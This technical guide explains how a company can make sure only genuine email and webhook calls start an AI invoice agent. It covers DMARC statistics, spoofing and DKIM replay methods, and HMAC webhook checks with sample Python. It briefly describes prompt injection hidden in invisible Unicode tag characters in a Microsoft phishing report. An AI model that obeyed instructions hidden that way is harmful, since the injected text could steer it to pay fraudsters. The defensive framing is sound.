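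Cloudflare Radar's "spoof" rate was 15.37% of messages in the third quarter of 2026. This rate covers more than mail that forges an exact domain. Only 10.74% of messages failed DMARC or came from a domain without a record, so if the percentages cover the same mail, at least 4.6% of all messages passed DMARC but still counted as spoofs. The rate comes from Cloudflare's own classifier, which presumably also catches false display names and lookalike domains. Rates for recent months are unreliable because Cloudflare continues to reclassify mail after a month ends. TechnologyChecker first reported a spoof rate of 23.56% for June, but by September the same query returned 14.82%.

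Neither company's figures directly show how much malicious mail passes DMARC, but the Radar data allow a rough minimum. In April 2026, 89.22% of messages passed, which leaves 10.78% that did not. Cloudflare classed 15.84% of that month's messages as malicious. Suppose that every message without a pass was malicious, which is the assumption most favourable to DMARC:

```
malicious messages                      15.84%
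messages that did not pass DMARC        10.78%
malicious messages that passed          at least 5.06% of all mail
as a share of malicious mail            5.06 / 15.84 = 32%
```

At least about a third of April's malicious mail therefore passed DMARC, if Cloudflare's classifier identified malicious mail correctly. The real share was almost certainly higher, because the messages that did not pass also include genuine forwarded mail and genuine mail from domains without a record. April had a lot of malicious mail, however, and the same calculation for the third quarter gives a minimum of zero, because the share of malicious messages (10.71%) was just below the share without a pass (10.74%). We can't tell from these data whether the true proportion changed between the two periods.

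Attackers can get such a pass using their own domain, but the invoice agent's supplier list would stop most of those messages. An attacker's message is more worrying when it comes from a domain on the list.

### What the bulk-sender rules changed

The main pressure on senders has come from the large mailbox providers. In October 2023, Google announced requirements for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in one day, in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google argued that many of these bulk senders did not secure their systems properly, which let attackers hide among them. The rules took effect in February 2024, when Yahoo introduced similar ones. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail.

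Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all require bulk senders to use SPF and DKIM and to publish a DMARC record, but they accept a DMARC policy of "none". Yahoo also requires mail to pass DMARC, and Microsoft requires alignment with SPF or DKIM. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail began enforcing its rules more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks them.

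Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's published figures on the effect of the rules. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and the reduction in 2024 came to 265 billion messages. If both figures describe the same year, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Google was assessing its own policy, and Valimail profits when companies adopt authentication. Berezin's long-running data provide a little independent support, showing a visible jump in the number of DMARC records after the rules took effect.

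The rules did much less for enforcement. Berezin found that 58,064 domains publish exactly the same record:

```
v=DMARC1; p=none;
```

Another 32,682 have the same text without the final semicolon. These records give no address for reports, so the owner doesn't learn about forgeries. Berezin concludes that the rules led owners to publish DMARC records that enforce nothing. In the 30 days before the July 2026 scan, the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points. EasyDMARC is more optimistic and describes a shift from compliance to enforcement, though only about 9% of the domains it examined combine an enforcing policy with reports.

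For an agent that requires an aligned pass, the rules achieved more than the enforcement figures suggest. Yahoo and Microsoft required bulk senders to make their mail pass in the name of their own domain, and the agent can check for that pass even when the domain's policy is none. The benefit is smaller for mail from ordinary suppliers. A paper merchant that sends a few hundred invoices a month isn't a bulk sender, so only an older, weaker Gmail rule applies to it, which requires some form of authentication. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% when Google introduced that rule. But the authentication need not be aligned. An SPF pass for a billing company's domain might be enough for Gmail, but the supplier's invoice would still lack an aligned pass.

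### What requiring an aligned pass costs

A supplier's DMARC policy doesn't affect whether its genuine mail can pass, so the company can require an aligned pass from all 200 suppliers without waiting for any of them to enforce DMARC. A person then has to handle genuine mail that can't pass.

Cloudflare Radar's data suggests a rough ceiling on the share of mail that is genuine but lacks a DMARC pass. If the invoice mailbox received the same mix of mail as Cloudflare's customers, 10.74% of messages would lack a pass, and the genuine share would be lower because some of those messages would be malicious. The rate could be higher for a mailbox full of small suppliers, which receives less of the well-authenticated bulk mail that raises the average pass rate. It could also be lower, since the company knows its suppliers and can ask them to fix their settings. The table gives the time spent checking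 at three possible rates for 4,000 messages a month, assuming 21 working days and an invented three minutes per check.

| Genuine mail that can't be verified | Messages a month | Messages each working day | Staff time a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | About 2 | 2 hours |
| 3% | 120 | About 6 | 6 hours |
| 10% | 400 | About 19 | 20 hours |

Twenty hours a month is a real expense, but it is small compared with the sums fraudsters ask for. In the attempted email thefts that Cloudflare's analysts identified in 2025, the average request was about $49,000. At a hypothetical labour cost of $40 an hour, a year of checking at the 10% rate would cost $9,600. Requiring an aligned pass would not stop every such fraud, because some fraudsters write from a partner's hijacked account and their mail passes, but preventing one average theft every five years would cover the cost.

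Some messages without a DMARC pass need no attention. In Radar's data, 5.26% of messages came from domains without a DMARC record, and the receiver's rule for a result of `none` admits those with a matching DKIM signature. DMARCguard found that 28.8% of domains have SPF or DKIM but no DMARC. The rule doesn't help suppliers in this group who rely on SPF alone.

Failures also tend to come from the same senders month after month. If each of the 200 suppliers sent 20 of the 4,000 messages, the 400 unverifiable messages could be everything sent by 20 misconfigured suppliers, and phoning those 20 might remove most of the work. The faults are often simple. The invalid DMARC records that Länge and colleagues examined included policies spelled "non" and "quarantinei", and many records had a mistake in the address for reports. DMARCguard found that 4.8% of domains with SPF exceed the limit of ten DNS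 lookups. The SPF check then returns an error, so mail from those domains needs DKIM to pass. Failures caused by forwarding are harder to fix because the supplier's settings may be correct.

The company can measure its own rate before it lets the agent act. Its mail server already records a DMARC result for each message, so the receiver can log a month of results by sender while people still handle the invoices. The log would show whether the rate is closer to 1% or 10%, and which suppliers to call first. It is better to do this early, because a clerk who has to release 19 genuine messages every day will probably stop looking closely at them and could release a forged invoice from the same queue.

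Exempting a supplier whose mail keeps failing authentication would immediately shorten the queue, but exemptions like this let through many of the forged emails that Microsoft counted.

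## How unwanted senders still pass the email checks

Hostile mail can pass the checks even at a company that makes no exemptions. An attacker can authenticate a lookalike domain of their own, send from a server that a supplier's SPF record authorises, or resend a message that the supplier's server signed. Faults on the receiving side let in other messages, because one program checks the mail and another acts on it. The right defence depends on what the attacker controls.

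### A domain the attacker owns

A message from a lookalike domain can correctly pass DMARC, because the domain's owner did authorise it, even though the address is made to look like someone else's. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a dozen ways to disguise a sender but doesn't measure how well any of them works. An attacker can put a supplier's whole email address in the display name, which some mail programs show instead of the real address. They can also register the supplier's name under a different domain ending, add a word to it, replace an "m" with "rn", or use Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones.

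These tricks work on people, but they can fool code only if it compares less than the complete address. In every row of this table, the attacker owns the domain that DMARC checks, so the message passes the check.

| From line | Faulty rule that would accept it as Norley's |
|---|---|
| `"accounts@norley.example" <pay@quickpost.example>` | The line contains the supplier's address |
| `norley.example@quickpost.example` | The address contains the supplier's domain |
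| `accounts@norley.example.quickpost.example` | The domain begins with the supplier's domain |
| `accounts@my-norley.example` | The domain ends with the supplier's domain |

An exact comparison rejects all four. The code should first convert any domain with non-Latin letters to the ASCII form that the DNS uses, as Clayton and colleagues require for DKIM2. A Cyrillic imitation of a supplier's name then starts with "xn--" and can't match the original.

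Lookalike domains are still dangerous when a person decides which senders to allow. A clerk who finds an invoice from my-norley.example in the review queue may assume that Norley has changed its address and add the new one to the supplier list. From then on, the attacker's mail starts the agent. The clerk should confirm any new address by phoning a number the company already has, because a number in the email could be the attacker's.

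In September 2026, Microsoft reported on a phishing campaign that used attacker-owned domains in bulk and sent offers of business loans through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform. Microsoft noticed the campaign through a search pattern that matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, fell by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May. Finance-themed domains accounted for about 96% of the matches, and the sender used 148 of them on the first day. The names of the 20 busiest all combined words from the same set of 28, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding".

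Microsoft wrote the search pattern to find prompt injection. It matches invisible Unicode "tag" characters, which can spell out instructions that a model reads but a person can't see. In the messages Microsoft examined, though, the sender had put a tag character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would miss it. The hidden characters carried no instructions to a model, so the campaign is evidence about ordinary phishing. The trick seems to have gained the sender little, since other layers of Microsoft's protection flagged over 99% of the messages.

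Microsoft notes that the platform's good reputation and authentication can make such mail look like ordinary marketing. Many of the envelope addresses were at a subdomain of the domain in the From line. If that subdomain's SPF record authorised the platform, the message had an aligned SPF pass.

The invoice agent's supplier list would have rejected all of these messages. A list of blocked domains would have worked less well, because the sender kept replacing the domains. But the names were generic, so the campaign reveals little about attackers who imitate a particular supplier. Microsoft also recommends removing invisible characters before an email reaches an AI assistant, which the receiver can easily do. Microsoft found only one routine legitimate use for these characters, in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which an invoice agent doesn't need.

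### Servers that a supplier shares with strangers

An SPF record authorises servers, not people. Suppose that another supplier, Tarn Print, rents web space from a hosting company with thousands of customers, and its SPF record authorises the hosting company's servers. Another customer of the same company might be able to send this:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.buyer.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=tarnprint.example;
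    dkim=none;
    dmarc=pass header.from=tarnprint.example
```

The attacker has put Tarn Print's domain in both the envelope and the From line, so the SPF pass is aligned and DMARC passes. A reject policy doesn't help, because it applies only to messages that fail DMARC. Tarn Print's practice of signing its own mail doesn't help either, because DMARC requires only one aligned pass and the attacker can leave the signature out.

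*Lazy Gatekeepers* measured how many IP addresses SPF records authorise, using scans of 12.8 million domains from January to May 2023. Of the domains with an SPF record, 34.7% (about 2.5 million) authorised more than 100,000 addresses, while about a third authorised fewer than 20. Nearly all of the 2.5 million got their long lists through `include`, an instruction that adds a provider's servers to the customer's record. Microsoft's list covered 491,520 addresses and Google's 328,960.

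The danger depends on whether the provider stops one customer from sending in another's name, not on the number of authorised addresses alone. The researchers tested this by renting web space from five hosting companies, for about €30 in total, and sending themselves mail with forged senders. They succeeded at four of the five and could get a valid SPF pass for 26,095 domains, including those of banks, health insurers and political parties. One company accounted for 24,959 of these domains. Another authorised only 514 addresses but exposed 713 domains, while the one company where forging failed authorised 672 addresses.

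Five companies are too few to estimate how common the fault is. The researchers told the vulnerable companies about it, and those may have fixed it since. The experiment tested SPF, not DMARC, but the alignment rule leaves little doubt about the DMARC result for any of these domains that has a DMARC record.

The same scan found 36,743 cases in which an SPF record referred to a domain that did not exist. If such a domain is for sale, an attacker can exploit the reference without sharing a host with anyone. They can register the domain and publish an SPF record there that authorises their own server to send email for every domain that still refers to it.

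The receiver can counter both attacks by requiring an aligned DKIM pass from every supplier that normally signs. A month of logged results will show which suppliers sign, and the company can record this next to each one's address. The forgery above then fails, because sharing a server with Tarn Print doesn't give the attacker Tarn Print's private key. This protection is lost if the hosting company holds the key and signs whatever its customers send. The company can ask suppliers that use only SPF to turn on DKIM, and have a person check their invoices until they do.

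### Genuine messages sent on to new recipients

A DKIM signature doesn't cover the envelope, which holds the address where mail servers deliver the message. Anyone with a copy of a signed message can send it to somebody else without invalidating the signature. Chuang, Crocker and colleagues (2023) write in *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* that this attack, called DKIM replay, was only hypothetical when engineers developed DKIM but has since become common. Typically, a spammer sends one message from an account at a reputable provider to their own mailbox, then resends the signed copy to thousands or millions of people. A single replayed message looks the same as one that somebody forwarded honestly.

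In April 2025, attackers used replay to send what looked like a notice from Google about a subpoena for the contents of the recipient's account. It had Google's real no-reply address in the From line, and it passed DMARC. EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* explains how its researchers reproduced the attack:

1. The attacker registered a domain and created a mailbox there. The address began with "me@", which, Malwarebytes' *All Gmail users at risk from clever replay attack* explains, made the message look as though it was for the reader.
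2. The attacker opened a trial Google business account for the same domain and created an app that could ask for access to the account.
3. As the app's name, they entered a whole paragraph containing the false notice and a link.
4. They granted the app access. Google's system automatically sent a security alert to the mailbox, with the app's name in the text, and signed it.
5. A forwarding rule at the mailbox provider sent the alert on to the victims.

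Google's system inserted the attacker's paragraph before signing the alert, so the signature covered that paragraph along with the rest of the body. It didn't cover the address the forwarding server delivered the alert to. SPF passed only for the forwarder's domain, so the alert passed DMARC only because of Google's signature.

According to EasyDMARC, Google has since limited what developers can enter as an app's name, but other gaps remain. Tech.co's *Clever New Scam Targets Gmail Users* describes a similar scam in which adding an email address to a PayPal account made PayPal send a confirmation message.

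An attacker who replays an email can't change the signed content, so the attack was useful only because Google let a stranger write part of the message. Some services make replay unnecessary. Veit and colleagues give the example of a file-sharing site that lets users add a note when they share a document. The site emails the attacker's note directly to the victim, so the delivery address is also correct.

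Billing services that send every customer's invoices from one domain could create the same risk for the invoice agent. If a supplier uses such a service and the company puts the service's domain on its supplier list, anyone who opens an account there can start the agent. The company should ask that supplier to send invoices from its own domain, or have a person process them.

An attacker can use a supplier's own website to get a signed message to replay. Suppose Norley's enquiry form emails visitors a copy of what they typed. An attacker types a notice of new bank details, receives a copy signed by norley.example and resends it to invoices@buyer.example. The message passes DMARC and meets the requirement for an aligned DKIM signature. But the From address is probably something like noreply@norley.example, which isn't on the supplier list, and the To line still contains the attacker's address.

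The To line is reliable only if the DKIM signature covers it. Chuang and colleagues report that attackers sometimes add To or Subject lines to a replayed message when the signature doesn't cover them. The Authentication-Results header doesn't list the covered headers, so the receiver has to find the signature that passed and look for "to" in its `h` tag. The receiver should also hold any message with two To lines, since the signature may cover only one of them.

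Other defences against replay suit large mailbox providers better than a single company. A provider can count how often the same signature arrives, although mailing lists also produce many copies. The company's invoice mailbox may receive only one copy, so counting is less useful there. The company can still record the signatures it has accepted and refuse a second copy of a genuine invoice, which it might otherwise pay twice. A signer can retire its keys sooner, and EasyDMARC recommends changing them at least every 30 days for high-risk domains, but Chuang and colleagues point out that attackers act very quickly. The extra signatures in DKIM2 would show the receiver which domain passed a message on.

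### Mail that skips or confuses the check

The receiver can misread a genuine DMARC result if its code and the mail server identify different senders. A message should have one From line, but an attacker can write two. The server might then check quickpost.example while the agent's code reads norley.example. *Lazy Gatekeepers* cites work by Shen and colleagues, who developed attacks on email authentication that exploit similar differences in how programs implement the standards.

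The receiver can protect itself by using a standard mail parser, accepting only messages that have one From line with one address, and checking that the address's domain is identical to `header.from`. Under the DKIM2 draft by Clayton and colleagues, a From line with more than one address can never count as authentic.

Mail can also reach a mailbox without going through the server that should filter it. Other servers look up a domain's MX record in the DNS to find where to deliver its mail. Many companies point this record at a filtering service, which passes the mail on to a separate mailbox host such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email. An attacker can ignore the MX record and connect directly to the mailbox host, unless the host refuses such connections.

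Some of the attacks use Direct Send, an Exchange Online feature that lets a company's printers and applications email its own mailboxes from its own domain without logging in (Microsoft, *Introducing more control over Direct Send in Exchange Online*, 2025). One campaign that began in May 2025 affected more than 70 organisations, according to a count by the security company Varonis cited in Expert Insights' *Phishing Campaign Exploits M365 “Direct Send” Feature To Bypass Secure Email Gateways*. Cisco Talos' *Reducing abuse of Microsoft 365 Exchange Online's Direct Send* also reports increased abuse of the feature.

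Microsoft disputes that Direct Send is the cause. Its *Phishing actors exploit complex routing and misconfigurations to spoof domains* (2026) blames MX records that point to another service, combined with weak protection against forgery. It says that customers whose MX records point directly to Microsoft are not vulnerable to this attack. One of its sample messages failed both SPF and DMARC and had no DKIM signature, but was still delivered. The header recorded `action=none` and a reason code for complex routing.

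Another sample was an attempt at invoice fraud. The email had the accounts department's own address in both the To and From lines and the chief executive's name as the display name. An invented email thread below the request showed the chief executive apparently approving the payment. The attachments included an invoice for $9,860, a tax form and a forged letter from a bank.

Neither message had a DMARC pass, so a receiver that requires one would have refused both. But internal mail may have no DMARC result because it never arrived from outside, so a developer might tell the code to trust anything marked as internal. That exception could let these forgeries through, because Microsoft found that they carry the header `X-MS-Exchange-Organization-InternalOrgSender` with the value "True". Other headers show the true origin, listing the direction as "Incoming" and the sender's login status as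 "Anonymous". If a message has the company's own domain and an anonymous sender, the receiver should send it to a person.

Direct connections can also defeat the Authentication-Results check. Suppose mx.buyer.example filters the company's mail and a separate host stores it. An attacker connects directly to the storage host and delivers a forged invoice with a fake Authentication-Results header, which names mx.buyer.example as the server that checked the message and reports a DMARC pass for norley.example.

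Normally mx.buyer.example would delete the forged header, but it never handles the message. The mailbox host may run its own checks and record a failure under its own name. The agent's code then discards that correct result and accepts the forged one, because it uses only headers that carry the name mx.buyer.example.

The company can prevent this by making the mailbox host accept mail only from mx.buyer.example. In Exchange Online, an administrator does so with an inbound connector that identifies the filtering server, preferably by its certificate. Microsoft's Reject Direct Send setting, which is off by default, isn't a substitute because it checks only the envelope sender. A message with quickpost.example in the envelope and buyer.example in the From line gets past it. An administrator can test the connector by trying to deliver a message with the forged header directly to the mailbox host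 from outside.

### What to compare besides the DMARC result

The receiver can make four more comparisons before an email starts the agent. Each one also delays some genuine mail.

| Comparison | What it stops | Genuine mail it delays |
|---|---|---|
| The full From address is on the supplier list | Lookalike domains, false display names and other mailboxes at the supplier | Invoices from a supplier's new address |
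| The verified domain is the one approved for that supplier, with an aligned DKIM pass if the supplier normally signs | Forgeries from shared servers | Mail whose signature broke on the way |
| The signed To line contains one of the company's invoice addresses | Replays of messages meant for somebody else | Blind copies, and mail from suppliers whose signatures leave out the To line |
| Staff have already confirmed an invoice from this address | Addresses that somebody added to the list by mistake | The first invoice from each new supplier |

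The third comparison needs a list of addresses that includes the old address of the competitor the company bought, because invoices that arrive through that address still have it in the To line.

Past contact should count only if somebody at the company checked an earlier invoice from the sender and found it genuine. If the receiver only counted earlier messages, an attacker could build up a history by sending harmless ones for a few weeks. It is also not enough that an email appears to reply to one of the company's own. Replies carry the original message's identifier, which the receiver can look up in its sent mail, but anyone who has seen the original can copy the identifier.

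The receiver can also use the history to notice changes. If Norley has signed 50 invoices with `d=norley.example` and the next one arrives with only an SPF pass, the receiver should hold it even though DMARC passes. Norley may have changed its billing software, and a phone call will confirm whether it did.

None of these comparisons would stop an attacker who has taken over accounts@norley.example, because their mail comes from the right address with a valid signature and a genuine history.

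## Checking that a webhook is genuine and new

Anyone who knows a webhook address can send something to it, as with an email address. The payments company Stripe, for example, requires the addresses it calls to be publicly accessible over HTTPS. HTTPS encrypts the request and lets the caller confirm that it has reached the right server, but it doesn't normally identify the caller. If the invoice agent's receiver started a run for every request in the right format, an outsider who found the address in a log file could start one by sending a made-up support ticket, without the support desk knowing.

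A long random address is hard to guess, but it then works as a password that appears in logs and on settings pages. Signatures are safer because the sender can prove it holds a secret without sending the secret.

### How an HMAC signature works

The usual method is HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). The support desk and the receiver hold the same secret key. Before sending an event, the desk's software runs the key and the message through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short, fixed-length result that nobody can practically reverse. It sends this result, called the tag, with the message. The receiver does the same calculation with its own copy of the key. If its result matches the tag, whoever made the tag had the key, and the message hasn't changed since.

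Standard Webhooks, an open specification that several providers follow, calculates the tag like this:

```
tag = HMAC-SHA256(secret, id.timestamp.body)
```

The id identifies the event, the timestamp gives the sending time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the body is the content. The dots are ordinary characters that separate the three parts. HMAC-SHA256 applies the hash function SHA-256 twice:

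```
HMAC(K, m) = SHA256( (K ⊕ opad) || SHA256( (K ⊕ ipad) || m ) )
```

K is the key, padded to 64 bytes, and m is the message. The symbol ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, || joins them end to end, and ipad and opad are fixed patterns. The second pass is there because, with the simpler formula SHA256(K || m), someone who had seen one message and its tag could add text to the end of the message and calculate a valid tag for the longer version without knowing the key.

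Developers can test their code against the example in GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries*, where the secret "It's a Secret to Everybody" and the payload "Hello, World!" produce a tag that begins 757107ea.

HMAC's main weakness is that both sides hold the same key, so a thief who copies it from the receiver's settings can sign events as if they came from the support desk.

### Verifying a call in order

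This Python function checks a call under the Standard Webhooks scheme. `KEY` is the decoded secret, and `raw_body` holds the bytes exactly as they arrived.

```python
def receive(headers, raw_body):
    msg_id  = headers["webhook-id"]
    sent_at = headers["webhook-timestamp"]
    signed  = f"{msg_id}.{sent_at}.".encode() + raw_body
    digest  = hmac.new(KEY, signed, hashlib.sha256).digest()
    expected = "v1," + base64.b64encode(digest).decode()

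    received = headers["webhook-signature"].split(" ")
    if not any(hmac.compare_digest(expected, tag) for tag in received):
        return 401
    if abs(time.time() - int(sent_at)) > 300:
        return 400
    save_and_queue_once(msg_id, raw_body)
    return 200
```

The receiver has to keep the raw bytes because the tag depends on every one of them. Many web frameworks convert a JSON body into a data structure. If the code then turns the structure back into text, the spacing or field order may change, and then the tag of a genuine call won't match. Slack tells developers who use the Python framework Flask to read the raw data before anything else in the request. A proxy that rewrites the body causes the same failure.

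After calculating the expected tag, the function compares it with the received one using `compare_digest`, which takes the same time however much of the tag is right. An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong character, so a guess with more correct leading characters takes slightly longer to fail. GitHub's tags have 64 characters with 16 possible values each. An attacker who could measure the delay perfectly would need at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses to forge one, instead of up to 16^64. Network delays make such measurements hard, but using the safe comparison has no drawback.

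The timestamp check rejects calls dated more than 300 seconds in the past or future. Without the future limit, a call dated ahead would stay usable for longer. Both computers need accurate clocks for this check. Stripe's libraries use the same five-minute limit by default, and setting it to 0 turns the check off rather than making it stricter.

`save_and_queue_once` records the event's id and puts the event in a queue for the agent, unless the id is already recorded. It has to do both in one database transaction. If it recorded the id and then crashed before queueing the event, the event would be lost, because the receiver would refuse the sender's next attempt as a repeat. And if it looked up the id in one step and saved it in another, two copies that arrived together could both be queued. The id check also has to come after the tag check. Otherwise an attacker who could predict ids could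 send forged calls with those ids, and the receiver would ignore the genuine events as repeats.

The agent starts only when it takes the event from the queue, after the receiver has replied. Stripe advises receivers to send a success code before doing any slow work. An agent run can take minutes, and a sender that gets no reply in that time may treat the delivery as failed and send the event again.

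A receiver should return an error code for a call with a bad signature. Bastion, which signs its own webhooks, warns that returning 200 and silently discarding the call stops the sender from retrying and hides faults in the receiver, such as an outdated key. A call with a repeated id should get a 200 because the receiver already has the event.

### Four calls to the invoice agent

Suppose the support desk's software follows Standard Webhooks and sends this call (the tag is invented and shortened):

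```
POST /hooks/desk
Host: agent.buyer.example
webhook-id: evt_5512
webhook-timestamp: 1796461200
webhook-signature: v1,mZ4k...

{"type":"ticket.created","ticket":5512,"invoice":4471,"amount":1200}
```

An attacker has a copy of the whole request, perhaps from a debugging log, but not the key. The receiver gets the genuine call and three calls from the attacker.

| Call | Tag | Age | Id | Result |
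|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine call | Matches | 2 seconds | New | The agent's queue gets the event |
| A copy with the amount changed from 1200 to 9200 | Doesn't match | Not checked | Not checked | The tag comparison stops it |
| An exact copy after 20 seconds | Matches | 20 seconds | Already recorded | The id check stops it |
| An exact copy after 20 minutes | Matches | 1,200 seconds | Not checked | The timestamp check stops it |

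The altered call differs by one byte, but this changes the whole tag, and the attacker can't calculate the new tag without the key. The tag also covers the timestamp and id, so the attacker can't change the timestamp to make the late copy look recent, or give the early copy a new id.

With only the timestamp check, the attacker could have repeated the call for five minutes. One copy a second would start about 300 runs, each of which might schedule a payment. The id check alone would stop the repeats, but the receiver would have to keep every id for as long as the key was in use. With both checks, it can delete each id after ten minutes, because a call whose timestamp is 300 seconds ahead of the receiver's clock stays valid for 600 seconds.

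A receiver needs to keep event ids for longer to recognise legitimate retries. According to Prividium's *Verifying Signatures*, a guide to webhooks that follow the standard, an event keeps the same id across retries. Stripe retries automatically for up to three days and lets staff resend an event for up to 30 days, with a new timestamp and signature each time. If the support desk did the same, a receiver that deleted ids after ten minutes could run the agent twice for one ticket. Keeping ids for 30 days avoids this, and at 1,000 events a day the receiver would store only 30,000 short strings.

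Stripe also sometimes generates two events with different ids for the same change. Stripe suggests recognising these by the event type and the id of the object they describe. It would be sensible for the invoice agent to refuse a second payment for invoice 4471 whatever the event's id, since a person could also open two tickets about one invoice.

### What GitHub, Stripe, Slack and Standard Webhooks sign

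These four schemes all use HMAC-SHA256, but they sign different things.

| Scheme | What the tag covers | Protection against replay | Changing the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Body | No signed time; the delivery id is in an unsigned header | The owner edits the secret; GitHub describes no overlap |
| Stripe | Timestamp and body | Five minutes by default; the event id is in the signed body | The old key can stay valid for up to 24 hours |
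| Slack | Version, timestamp and body | Five minutes in Slack's example | The owner regenerates the secret; Slack describes no overlap |
| Standard Webhooks | Id, timestamp and body | Signed time and signed id | Several tags can accompany one call during a change |

GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* recommends using the `X-GitHub-Delivery` header to protect against replays, since each event has its own delivery id. But GitHub calculates the signature from only the secret and the payload, so the signature doesn't cover the delivery id. An attacker with a copy of a genuine delivery could resend it with a new id. The signature would still match, and the receiver would treat the copy as a new event. Checking the delivery id therefore stops accidental repeats and attackers who leave the id unchanged, but not attackers who replace it.

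The receiver can record the tag instead. The same body and secret always produce the same tag, so an exact copy of an accepted request carries a tag the receiver has already recorded. Without a signed time, the receiver has to keep these tags until the secret changes, after which the old copies no longer pass the signature check. The receiver would treat the second of two genuine events with identical bodies as a replay, but this should be rare because most event bodies contain something unique.

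GitHub also puts the type of event in a header, `X-GitHub-Event`, which the signature doesn't cover. An attacker could resend a signed body with a different event type in the header, so the receiver should check that the body has the fields expected for that type. The action within the type, such as opening or closing an issue, is in the signed body.

The schemes also differ in how easy it is to change a key. While two Stripe keys are active, Stripe sends one tag for each, and the receiver accepts the call if either matches, so a company can update its servers over a day without losing events. If the old key was stolen, the company should use Stripe's option to end it immediately, because the thief could otherwise keep signing events for those 24 hours.

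GitHub lets the owner choose the secret, so the company can make the old and new secrets overlap. The company adds the new secret to the receiver alongside the old one, changes the setting at GitHub, and removes the old secret once calls signed with the new one arrive. Slack generates the secret itself, so the company can't add it to the receiver in advance, and calls that arrive between the regeneration and the receiver's update will fail the check. Slack keeps an old "client secret" valid for 24 hours, but that is a different credential, and a developer who confused the two might wrongly expect an overlap.

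Code written for one scheme can't check another's signatures, so developers have to adapt examples carefully. A Ruby sample in Stripe's guide builds an event from the body before checking the signature. If the check fails, the code sets an error response but doesn't stop, so it handles the forged event and then reports success. The same sample skips the check if the developer hasn't set a secret. Another Ruby sample on the page does stop when the check fails. GitHub sends no signature header if the owner hasn't set a secret, so a receiver must also refuse calls that lack the header.

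### Other ways to identify the caller

The simplest alternative is to send a secret in a header of every request, like the bearer tokens that start Anthropic's scheduled tasks. Anyone who copies the secret can use it. The secret also doesn't depend on the request body, so the receiver can't use it to detect a change made by a proxy after HTTPS decryption.

Public-key signatures, which DKIM also uses, remove the need to share a secret. The receiver holds only the sender's public key, which can't create signatures, so a thief who copied everything on the receiver still couldn't forge a call. Standard Webhooks allows these signatures too, and Starbridge signs its webhooks this way. However, the receiver must get the right public key. PayPal includes the address of its key in each request, according to ngrok's *Get webhooks secure it depends*, a survey by a company that sells webhook checking.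 A receiver that fetched the key from whatever address the request contained would accept an attacker's signature, so it must confirm that the address belongs to PayPal.

RFC 9421, an IETF standard for signing HTTP requests, lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. IETF's *Signature-Keys* (2026), a draft about distributing the public keys, contains this example:

```
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-key");
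    created=1732210000
```

This signature covers the kind of request, the host, the path, the header that carries the key and the time of signing. Signing the host and path prevents an attacker from resending the request to a different address that trusts the same key, which a signature over the body alone doesn't do. But the signature in this example doesn't cover the body, so to protect it the sender has to add a header with a hash of the body and sign that header. As with the `h` tag in DKIM, the receiver needs to check what the signature covers as well as whether it is valid.

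The August draft of *HTTP Signature Keys* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) offers eight ways to supply a public key. One of them puts the key in the request itself without naming the sender. A valid signature then shows only that the caller owns that key, and anyone can create a key. The invoice agent's receiver would have to compare the key in the request with the support desk's known key before accepting the call.

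Some providers send a signed token, usually a JSON Web Token, containing statements such as who issued it and when. If the event is sent outside the token, the token protects it only if it includes a hash of the body. The token also has a field for the signing algorithm, which an attacker can set to anything, so Bastion tells receivers to accept only HS256, the token format's name for HMAC-SHA256.

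Mutual TLS moves the check to the encrypted connection. The caller has to present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key, so a copied request is useless by itself. Slack offers this in addition to its signatures. The receiving company's front server requests the certificate, confirms that it bears the name `platform-tls-client.slack.com`, and passes that name to the application in a header. The front server must delete any copy of that header sent by the caller, or an attacker could write the name in, as with the forged Authentication-Results header in email. Ngrok considers mutual TLS more work than most webhooks justify.

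Finally, the receiver can accept calls only from the provider's published IP addresses. Stripe recommends this in addition to checking signatures. It blocks most outsiders with little effort, but anyone with an account at the provider may be able to call from the same addresses. For example, an attacker could create a GitHub repository and enter the company's webhook address in its settings. GitHub would then deliver the attacker's events from its own servers. Slack's certificate has a similar limit because it identifies Slack, not a particular customer's app. With a secret that belongs to one webhook, the receiver can distinguish the company's events from the attacker's.

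| Method | Ties the sender to the exact body | What a thief who copies the receiver's settings can do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in a header | No | Forge calls |
| HMAC | Yes | Forge calls |
| Public-key signature | If the signature covers the body | Nothing |
| Signed token | If the token contains the event or its hash | Forge calls if the token uses HMAC |
| Mutual TLS | Only during the connection | Nothing, if the settings contain no private key of the sender |
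| IP address list | No | Nothing |

For the support desk, HMAC with a signed time and ID is a reasonable choice. Public keys would be better if many of the company's systems had to check the same events, because an attacker could steal any copy of an HMAC key. With either method, a valid signature doesn't show who caused the event or whether the ticket contains a stranger's text.

### How many providers sign, and how many receivers check

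Svix's *The State of Webhooks 2027* examines the public documentation of 489 companies with APIs. Svix, which sells webhook software, has followed the same 100 companies since 2023. Among those that offer webhooks, the share using HMAC-SHA256 rose from 42% in 2023 to 59% in 2026, but the share with replay protection stayed at 40%. The 41% that didn't use HMAC-SHA256 in 2026 may still sign their webhooks, since some providers use public keys or older algorithms. Svix counted a practice as absent if the documentation didn't mention it, so the true shares may be higher.

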